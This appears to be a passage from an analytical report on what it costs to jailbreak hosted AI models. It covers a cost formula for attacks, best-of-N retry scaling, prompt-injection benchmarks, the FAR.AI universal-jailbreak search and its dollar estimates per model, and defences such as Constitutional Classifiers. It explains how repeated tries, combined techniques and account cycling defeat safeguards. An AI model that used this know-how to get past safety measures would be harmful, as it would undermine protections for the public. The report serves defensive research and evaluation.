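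Fixes also differ between ordinary software and AI models. A typical software flaw is in a specific part of the code. If a program doesn't check the length of an input, a programmer can add the check, and after that the exploit fails however often someone tries it. Nobody can point to the line of code that makes a model comply with a roleplay jailbreak, so the provider has to train the model or a classifier on examples and hope that it generalises to similar requests. Sometimes this works better than a patch, because a classifier may catch rewordings that its developers never saw. But its coverage is imprecise. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon bypass, for example, still misses a small share of attempts and catches some harmless coding requests. Known jailbreaks may therefore keep working even when providers respond quickly.

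Allodi and colleagues also assume that an exploit costs almost nothing to keep running. But abusers of a hosted model must pay for usage and replace the accounts they lose, so a provider can make even an old method unprofitable without fixing the weakness it exploits.

The assumption most at risk is that new exploits are expensive. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will generally give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now sees more flaws being rediscovered, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. If the cost of exploits keeps falling, attackers will have less reason to stay with old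 ones, just as they had little reason to ignore the second Internet Explorer flaw.

The use of AI to find flaws has so far hardly affected the exploitation figures. About 200 flaws became known as exploited within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, but cautions that exploitation often comes to light months or years later. An attacker who finds a flaw also still has to build a reliable exploit and make money from it.

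New jailbreaks would probably also become more common if they were easier to find, but the search for them is harder to hide. A software attacker can download a program and test ten thousand exploits on a private machine, whereas the AI lab that looked for ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning had to send every attempt to Anthropic.

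## What does a successful attack on a model cost?

An attacker who has to send every attempt to the provider must pay for usage and accounts. The simplest way to estimate the cost of a successful attack is to divide the average spend per target by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result. Someone who spends $2 on each of 100 targets and succeeds with 25 has paid $200 for 25 successes, or $8 each. In Florêncio and Herley's example of the bank customers' dogs, the same calculation gives $10,000 per opened account, far more than the $1,000 in it.

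For a hosted model, it helps to split the spending into parts, because different defences raise different parts of it.

### The cost formula

Suppose an attacker buys accounts at a price *a* each, and the provider bans each one after *n* requests on average. The accounts then cost the attacker *a/n* per request. The provider also charges *q* per request, for a total of *q + a/n*. If a fraction *p* of requests succeed, the attacker needs 1/*p* requests on average for each success, so the running cost of a success is (*q + a/n*)/*p*.

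The attacker may also have paid to find the method. If finding it cost *F*, and it yields *N* successes before the provider closes it, each success has to cover *F/N* of that cost. The full cost per success is therefore

C = F/N + (q + a/n)/p

| Term | Meaning | How a provider can change it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Cost of finding the method | Red teaming removes the easy methods, and bans make searching dearer |
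| N | Successes before the method is closed | Monitoring and quick fixes lower it |
| q | Price of a request | The provider can raise it, but honest customers pay too |
| a | Price of an account | Identity, phone and payment checks raise it |
| n | Requests an account makes before a ban | Abuse monitoring and coordinated-account detection lower it |
| p | Chance that a request succeeds | Refusal training and classifiers lower it |

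The numbers below are illustrative, though two have some basis in published figures. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 500 input tokens and 150 output tokens costs one cent. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that a prompt that had got past a model's safeguards once did so again about 20% of the time. So let *q* be $0.01 and *p* be 0.2, and suppose an account costs $5 and lasts 500 requests.

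Each request then costs two cents, half for usage and half for the account, and a success costs $0.10. Shorter account lifetimes and lower success rates change the running cost as follows:

| | Account lasts 500 requests | Account lasts 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of requests succeed | $0.10 | $1.30 |
| 2% of requests succeed | $1.00 | $13.00 |

Faster bans multiply the cost of a successful attack by 13, and better refusals multiply it by 10. Together they multiply it by 130, because the attacker needs ten times as many requests and each costs 13 times as much. A provider with a mediocre classifier and mediocre bans may therefore be better protected than one that spent its whole budget on only one of them.

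Bans have to be fairly quick to raise the attacker's costs much. The attacker spends equal amounts on usage and accounts when each account lasts *n = a/q* requests, which is 500 here. If accounts last much longer than that, usage makes up nearly all the cost. Halving the account lifetime from 10,000 requests to 5,000 would raise the running cost by only about 5%, but halving it from 40 to 20 would almost double it.

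Suppose the method cost $10,000 to find. This adds $0.10 to the cost of each success if attackers can use the method for 100,000 successes, but $100 if the provider closes it after 100, at which point the price of accounts hardly matters. Closing methods quickly doesn't raise the cost of an attack when *F* is zero, as it is for anyone who copies a public jailbreak or doesn't need one.

The dating-app studio didn't need one. Nearly all its requests succeeded, so *p* was close to 1 and each message cost roughly *q + a/n*. At the illustrative prices, its 2.36 million messages would have cost about $47,000 if each account lasted 500 requests and about $614,000 if each lasted 20. Better refusals would have made almost no difference unless the model had learned to recognise the scheme.

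### What moves each term

Research on jailbreak defences usually aims to lower *p*. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to review the whole conversation before each reply, weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of what the user wants, and then decide whether to help. Seven kinds of attack that spread a harmful request over several turns succeeded on average 74.9% of the time against the undefended model and 14.5% of the time against the trained one. If attackers spent the same amount on each model, each success would cost about five times as much against the trained one. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

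Rate limits don't appear in the formula because they control how fast an account can send requests, not how many it sends in its lifetime. They can still lower *n* if the provider takes a fixed time to detect and ban an abusive account. If that takes two days, an account limited to ten requests a day can send only 20 before the ban. Without a ban, the same limit only delays the attacker or makes them use more accounts at once.

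Higher account prices and faster bans also reinforce each other. When accounts last 500 requests, doubling the account price from $5 to $10 raises the running cost by half, from $0.10 to $0.15. When accounts last 20 requests, the same increase nearly doubles the running cost, from $1.30 to $2.55.

An attacker using stolen API keys doesn't pay the provider for requests or accounts. The keys' owner pays for the requests, and *a* becomes the cost of stealing or buying a working key. Raising usage prices therefore doesn't stop this attacker and makes the theft more expensive for the victim.

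Finding an attack method also takes requests, so account controls can raise that cost too. The testers who attacked Anthropic's older classifier system needed about 53,000 requests for each serious vulnerability they found. At two cents a request, that would cost roughly $1,100, or roughly $14,000 if each account lasted only 20 requests. Neither figure includes the testers' time, which may well be the larger expense.

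Whether any of these increases stops an attack depends on how much a success is worth to the attacker. An extra dollar per message would stop a spammer who earns a cent from each one, but it would hardly deter someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

Someone who wants only one answer must still buy an account and may waste most of it. With the illustrative numbers, he spends $5 on the account and about five cents on requests, so the answer costs him $5.05 rather than $0.10. Cutting the account lifetime to 20 requests raises this to only $5.11, because he will almost certainly succeed before the ban. But if the success rate is 2% with the same 20-request lifetime, he will usually lose an account before he gets his answer, so he needs about three accounts on average and spends roughly $15.50. Bans can therefore add much to his cost, but only when the safeguards make him try many times.

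### Trying again

An attacker's attempt budget is the number of tries he can make before his money, time or accounts run out. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that works 1% of the time would have about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model, without any jailbreak. It answered none of them on a single try, but when they sent each request 100 times in the same words, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

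A safety test that tries each request once can therefore miss many attacks that would succeed with repeated tries. But the formula assumes that *p* is the same for every request and every try, and an average success rate can hide large differences in *p*.

Suppose each try has a 20% chance of success on half of an attacker's requests and a 0.2% chance on the other half. The average is about 10%, which in the formula gives an 88% chance of success within 20 tries. But after 20 tries at each request, the attacker would have answers to only 51% of them. After 200 tries, the attacker would have answers to about two thirds, while the formula gives nearly 100%.

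The costs differ just as much. At two cents per attempt, an easy answer costs $0.10 and a hard one $10. An attacker who will take any answer can try each request once, move on, and pay about $0.20 per success, as the average success rate implies. If he needs one particular answer and it is hard, that figure understates his cost by a factor of 50. Bulk abusers can often settle for any answer. A scammer can drop a message that the model refuses to write, whereas someone following a recipe can't skip the difficult step.

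### How success grows with more tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* made the effect of large numbers of attempts widely known in 2024. The attack sends random variations of a harmful request until the model answers one of them. Hughes and colleagues ran it on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 tries each, and manually checked the answers their software had marked as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without variations. With the attack, it answered 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000.

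Plotted against the number of tries, the results looked like a power law:

−log(ASR) = c · k^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after *k* tries, and *c* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that *b* is about 0.28, so making ten times as many tries roughly halves −log(ASR). An attacker keeps succeeding, but each new success takes far more tries than the last. About 35 of the 159 requests were still unanswered after 10,000 tries each. At two cents a try, those failures would have cost about $7,000.

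Hughes and colleagues used such a curve to predict final success rates from the first 1,000 tries. Their average error was 4.6 percentage points, though their predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offered an explanation for the shape. They assumed that every harmful request has its own success probability, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large *k*, the success rate is then approximately

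1 − c · k^(−α)

where *c* is again a constant and *α* depends on how many requests have a success probability near zero. The more of them there are, the smaller *α* is and the more slowly the success rate rises. If *α* is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries still leaves 40% of the requests that had resisted so far. This method used 100 tries per request to predict success at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

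Ranking attacks by how well they do on the first try can also give the wrong order for a persistent attacker. One attack that Feng and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

Later work has questioned both formulas. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that one group of requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a long tail rarely did. A single beta distribution could not represent these two peaks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power law has a fixed exponent. In tests with up to 10,000 tries, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. If the exponent rises this way, a power law fitted to a small number of tries will underestimate the success rate with more tries, which may be why the 2024 forecasts were too low for some models.

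Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. After enough tries, only the hardest request in the set remains unbroken, and the curve follows the constant odds of breaking it on each try. With more test requests, the exponential stage starts later.

These results come from small open-weight models, and the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. When a person checked a sample from one model, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful. A stricter judge was right 79% of the time, and Biroli found the same drifting exponent using the stricter judge's labels. The evidence for the drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often these models give dangerous help.

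### Attempt budgets on current models

Much of the public data on attempt budgets for recent models comes from tests of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker needs no account and the cost formula doesn't apply directly. But these tests do show whether repeated attempts behave as if they were independent.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company, using 1,804 attacks that had already worked on several models. Fable 5.1 followed a planted instruction 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another company reached 9.2% within 15, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test that allowed 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,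 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below shows the rate that the formula for independent tries predicts from the first attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Larger budget | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 attempts | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 attempts | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 attempts | 6.5% | 8.6% |
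| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 attempts | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the success rate grew more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, and the gap was widest when the attacker had many attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 to 57.1% at 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the attacker never succeeded.

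Another test in Anthropic's document shows how unevenly successful attacks can be spread across scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. In nine of the scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had had a 9.26% chance of success, the probability of that happening in any given scenario would have been about four in a billion.

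However, the 9.26% success rate mostly reflects an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's classifiers had diverted 95% of the answered requests to it. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The attacker had also trained on the same 40 scenarios, a large advantage that real attackers usually lack. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for longer, its success rate rose to 56.87%, and it succeeded on all but two scenarios. In the cost formula, spending more on *F* had raised *p*, so an expensive method can pay for itself by making each later success cheaper.

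*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models (2026)* tracked a jailbreak attack that revises its prompt after each failure. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, further revision was producing very few additional successes. The most successful attack on Fable 5.1 didn't revise its prompts. When successes drop off this quickly, an attacker does best to try each request a few times, then switch to another request or method. A limit on retries will mainly hinder attackers who can't do either.

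### Do automated attackers succeed more often?

Dreadnode, a security company, runs a free site called Crucible where people practise attacking AI systems, for instance by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 Crucible challenges over 13 months. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand. Only 347 user-challenge pairings (5.2%) involved any automation.

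These are rates for eventually solving a challenge. Among individual attempts, 1.97% succeeded, which is close to the lower success rate in the worked example, so much of the eventual success came from repeated attempts. On the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. One automated session got a chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, after trying hundreds of small variations.

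The 22-percentage-point gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks doesn't measure how much automation itself helped, because users chose when to automate. People who can write an attack script probably know more about attacking models, and people who take the trouble to write one are probably more determined. Either difference would raise their success rate even if automation did nothing. Users also automated more on difficult challenges because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to write a script for a challenge that takes a few minutes by hand. The researchers think this may have exaggerated automation's advantage on the hardest challenges. It could also have hidden some of the advantage in the overall figures, because difficult challenges have lower success rates however people attack them.

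How the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. Their first sorting rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, before classifiers and language models sorted the rest, so the comparison is partly between people who kept going and people who stopped. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain more than 400,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset.

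Crucible is also free, so its users lose only time when an attempt fails. On a paid service with the illustrative prices, the session that took 614 attempts would have needed two accounts and about $16 if each account lasted 500 requests, or 31 accounts and about $161 if each lasted 20. The study is decent evidence that persistence works when attempts are free, but a provider can make attempts cost money.

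### What cost-aware metrics add

An attack success rate gives the same credit to an attack that works at once and to one that needs hundreds of requests. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a metric that takes off points for extra calls to the target model. They count calls rather than the attacker's own computing because every call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and step in. A successful attack scores

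1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where *K* is the number of calls after the first and *N*, in this formula, is the most extra calls allowed. A success on the first call scores 1, a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. The final score is the average over all the harmful requests.

In a test on 100 requests and three older open-weight models, the metric lowered the success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points for an attack with up to 250 steps and by 3.4 to 12 points for an attack with 20 steps. The rate for a single-step attack did not change.

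The new metric lowers an attack's success rate by at most a fifth, which is a very mild penalty for an attack that may need 20 times as many requests. Against Mistral, one of the models, the 20-step attack succeeded 31% of the time and the single-step attack 25% of the time. The metric scores them almost equally, at 24.8% and 25%. But if each step takes one call, the 20-step attack needs about 65 calls per success and the single-step attack needs four. The 20-step attack also received the maximum reduction on all three models because it always used its whole budget, so its scores don't show how early it could have stopped.

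Other researchers, whose work Menon and Cheng review, measure the computing operations, tokens or time an attack takes. Those figures are useful for working out what attackers spend running their own machines, which the provider can't see or charge for.

A cost per successful attack is only as reliable as the method used to judge success. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers had only translated the question. For the same spending, the cost per success is about 36 times higher under the second method. Repeated tries make a false success more likely, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as successes has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 90 tries.

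If the judge is sound, the number of calls per success can replace 1/*p* in the cost formula, and each provider can use its own prices and account lifetimes. In the Mistral comparison, at two cents a call, the 20-step attack costs about $1.29 per success and the single-step attack about $0.08. If the provider bans accounts after 20 requests, those costs rise to about $16.80 and $1.04.

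## How well do current models resist known attacks?

If a model falls to public jailbreaks, its provider has little left to make abuse expensive except account controls.

In July 2026, leading models differed greatly in how well they resisted known attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models with combinations of known techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's public ranking. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

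### How FAR.AI built the attacks

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Most came from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and the researchers added a few of their own. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work alone. The other 44 support the request, change its form or follow up on the model's first reply.

The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test them all. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses) assembled another 500 by hand.

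The team adapted most of the public methods because it expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. The test therefore measures resistance to known mechanisms in unfamiliar wording. These attacks are harder to resist than old prompts pasted from a forum, but an attacker willing to do some editing could easily write them.

Each combination had to work on requests from five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. There were 72 requests per field. Half asked for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running everything on everything would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

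| Stage | Requests per field | Success needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75%, which counts as universal |

A combination could pass in one field and fail in another. The first stage alone took 60,000 requests to each model. Three automated graders scored every answer for how fully it complied, whether it stayed on topic, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

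### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts include every combination that was universal in at least one field. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

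Developers seem to have worked hardest on biology. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies describes a similar gap. Breaking a model's biological safeguards took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks, so a provider that wants better resistance has to build it separately.

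The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound. If a tester tries 1,000 random combinations and none works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into dollars. The result, $14,200 before rounding, is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how much more than $14,200 an attacker would need.

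### What expertise added

The raw counts understate how much the red-teamer's experience helped, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

But the expert mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same fields as the random attacks. Timm and colleagues paired each of the two weaker models with each of the five fields, then ranked the ten pairings by how often random attacks succeeded and again by how often expert attacks succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The researchers concluded that expertise improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, but did not uncover different ones.

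If that holds generally, a provider with a small budget could use a cheap random search to find which fields need work, and save its experts for models that the search can't break.

However, the design makes this result more likely, because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks and spread the 500 combinations evenly over the 23 core techniques. An expert free to invent a new technique might have found a different kind of weakness. The correlation is also based on only ten pairings from two badly defended models. It doesn't show what an expert would add against Fable 5, where both methods found nothing.

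### What the dollar figures leave out

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, but has to find it and check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops those that fail, and confirms the rest on about a hundred.

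Under this method, one universal jailbreak in a chosen field other than biology costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the quick screening pays several times more. The method also explains why FAR.AI's launch post gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, while the second estimate is $206. The models rank in the same order under both estimates.

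These are estimates of *F* in the cost formula, the cost of finding a method, and they cover only the tokens an attacker buys. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team of specialists to build, and they leave out the cost of accounts. About one random combination in 16 was universal for Grok 4.5, so screening combinations and confirming a universal one would take more than 200 harmful requests. If the provider banned each $5 account after 20 of these requests, the attacker would need about a dozen accounts, adding about $60. That would roughly double the $58 estimate, but the total would still not be a serious obstacle.

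The test overstates the models' resistance because it excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly revise a prompt in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost much more to run, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The scores of zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show only that these models resisted fixed combinations of known techniques.

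The automated graders also tended to miss successful attacks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The counts of zero seem more reliable, because people who checked 200 answers from two earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, confirmed no successes.

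The graders and human reviewers looked for specific, usable detail but didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed answer can be wrong. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and argue that providers shouldn't count on it for protection.

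### Known weaknesses that stay open

Some providers leave known jailbreaks working. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

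Attackers refused by one model can go to another, so the worst-defended capable model matters to everyone. In response, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. A developer can meet the standard with defences that others already use and have described publicly.

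The standard is designed to detect weaknesses that developers could have closed with published methods. A model that passes could still fall to an adaptive attack or to a technique outside the list.

### Newer models

Developers have released several models since July, and other groups have tested some of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its attacks come from public contests and include both single messages and longer conversations.

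| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because Gray Swan records any single success, while FAR.AI required one method to work on three quarters of a field's requests. Even when the rate is low, a persistent attacker can still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one chemical success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts usually aren't independent, so the number of tries needed is probably higher.

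Models still vary widely in how well they resist attacks. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest of 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest. Contestants could adapt their attacks as they went, so these rates are not limited to known methods.

Grok may have improved. In August, F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a monthly bulletin from a company that sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5's ranking is a weaker guide than FAR.AI's to how models handle weapons requests, but the rise from last to third suggests that a developer can fix a great deal within months.

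### Classifiers that close known attacks

Most of the defences that FAR.AI recommends add a check outside the model's own refusal training. A provider can screen the request, the answer, the model's hidden reasoning and its internal signals, and an attack has to get past every layer in use. If, for example, refusal training stops 80% of attempts and a classifier stops 95% of the rest, only 1% get through. Layers add this much protection only if they fail on different attacks, since two filters that miss the same ones are little better than one.

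Anthropic has published the most detail about a defence of this kind. It deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

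According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a hypothetical but plausible volume, it would have refused 38,000 of them, nearly all from honest customers.

Cunningham and colleagues designed the second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, to reduce both drawbacks and close the gaps that attackers had found in the first. They built it in steps and had people attack each version. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions.

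| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Classifier compute (older system = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1.5 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | about 0.3 |
| Internal probe first, then probe and classifier together | lowest rate of the four | not comparable | under 0.04 |

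Checking the answer together with the question roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities but raised running costs by 50%. The third system reduced the cost by using two stages, in which a small classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Because the small classifier only forwards exchanges, its developers could set it to flag them on slight evidence without annoying customers.

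The largest saving in computation came from the probe, which adds almost no work because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The probe and a classifier that reads only text are useful together because they pick up partly different signals. If the older system in this comparison also added 23% to the computation required, the final version would add about 1%.

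At its rate of 0.05%, the final system would flag 5,000 exchanges a day on the imaginary service. Some of those would be real attacks, so it would block slightly less than 0.05% of honest requests.

The evidence that each step made the system more secure is weaker than the evidence that it made the system cheaper. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate, so the difference could be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. After more than 1,700 hours of work, no official tester had found an attack on the final system that produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

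Testers can also overrate a classifier if they count only the attacks it stops, since a model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this with a safety index, introduced on 1 December, that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. Part of the index tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. FAR.AI ranks models only by the cost of breaking them, so a developer's ranking doesn't improve if its model answers legitimate chemistry questions.

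These classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitution. The ones that Cunningham and colleagues tested screen for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were not designed to stop messages like the dating-app studio's.

### Learning from a few examples

No classifier will stop every attack, so a provider also needs a way to respond when someone finds a gap. Blocking the exact prompt is quick but achieves little, because an attacker can reword it. Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed a better method in *Rapid Response* (2024). The defender takes one or a few examples of a new jailbreak and has a language model write many variations with different wordings and harmful requests. The defender then trains a filter on these variations, hoping it will learn the technique behind them.

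Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing this after showing the defender a single example of each jailbreak strategy. The best one, retraining a classifier that reads incoming prompts, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on altered versions that differed more from the examples. If an attack had worked 24% of the time, a 240-fold cut would reduce that to once in a thousand tries, and a 15-fold cut to about once in 60. An attacker can therefore keep some of a method's effectiveness by changing it substantially.

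Anthropic adopted the idea for its deployed models. When it released Claude Opus 4, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it would generate synthetic jailbreaks resembling the ones it discovered and train new classifiers on them. But a targeted classifier can also cause more false refusals, as the fix for the Amazon bypass did. A provider that adds a filter after every incident could gradually undo the reduction that Constitutional Classifiers++ achieved.

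A quick repair achieves less when the attacker can cheaply find another jailbreak. Against Grok 4.5 in July, an attacker whose jailbreak had been fixed could have found a new one for about $58. Fixing jailbreaks one by one would not have worked unless each repair also blocked many similar ones. Timm and colleagues account for this in their second cost estimate, which gives less weight to ten small variations on one idea than to ten jailbreaks with little in common. A filter trained on variations might block the ten similar jailbreaks together, but blocking the ten dissimilar ones would probably take several rounds of repair.

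The provider also can't use this method until it has seen an example of the attack. Public jailbreaks are easy to collect, but the provider can only find private ones through monitoring or a researcher's report, so an attacker who uses one sparingly may keep it working for a long time.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic develops better internal systems for flagging harmful activity. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim more broadly as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

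The company that paused had one of the two best results in FAR.AI's test, but it evidently did not consider resistance to known attacks enough for the models it plans to release next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on how its developer safeguards it and tests those safeguards. As models become more capable, each successful jailbreak can do more harm, so a failure rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next.

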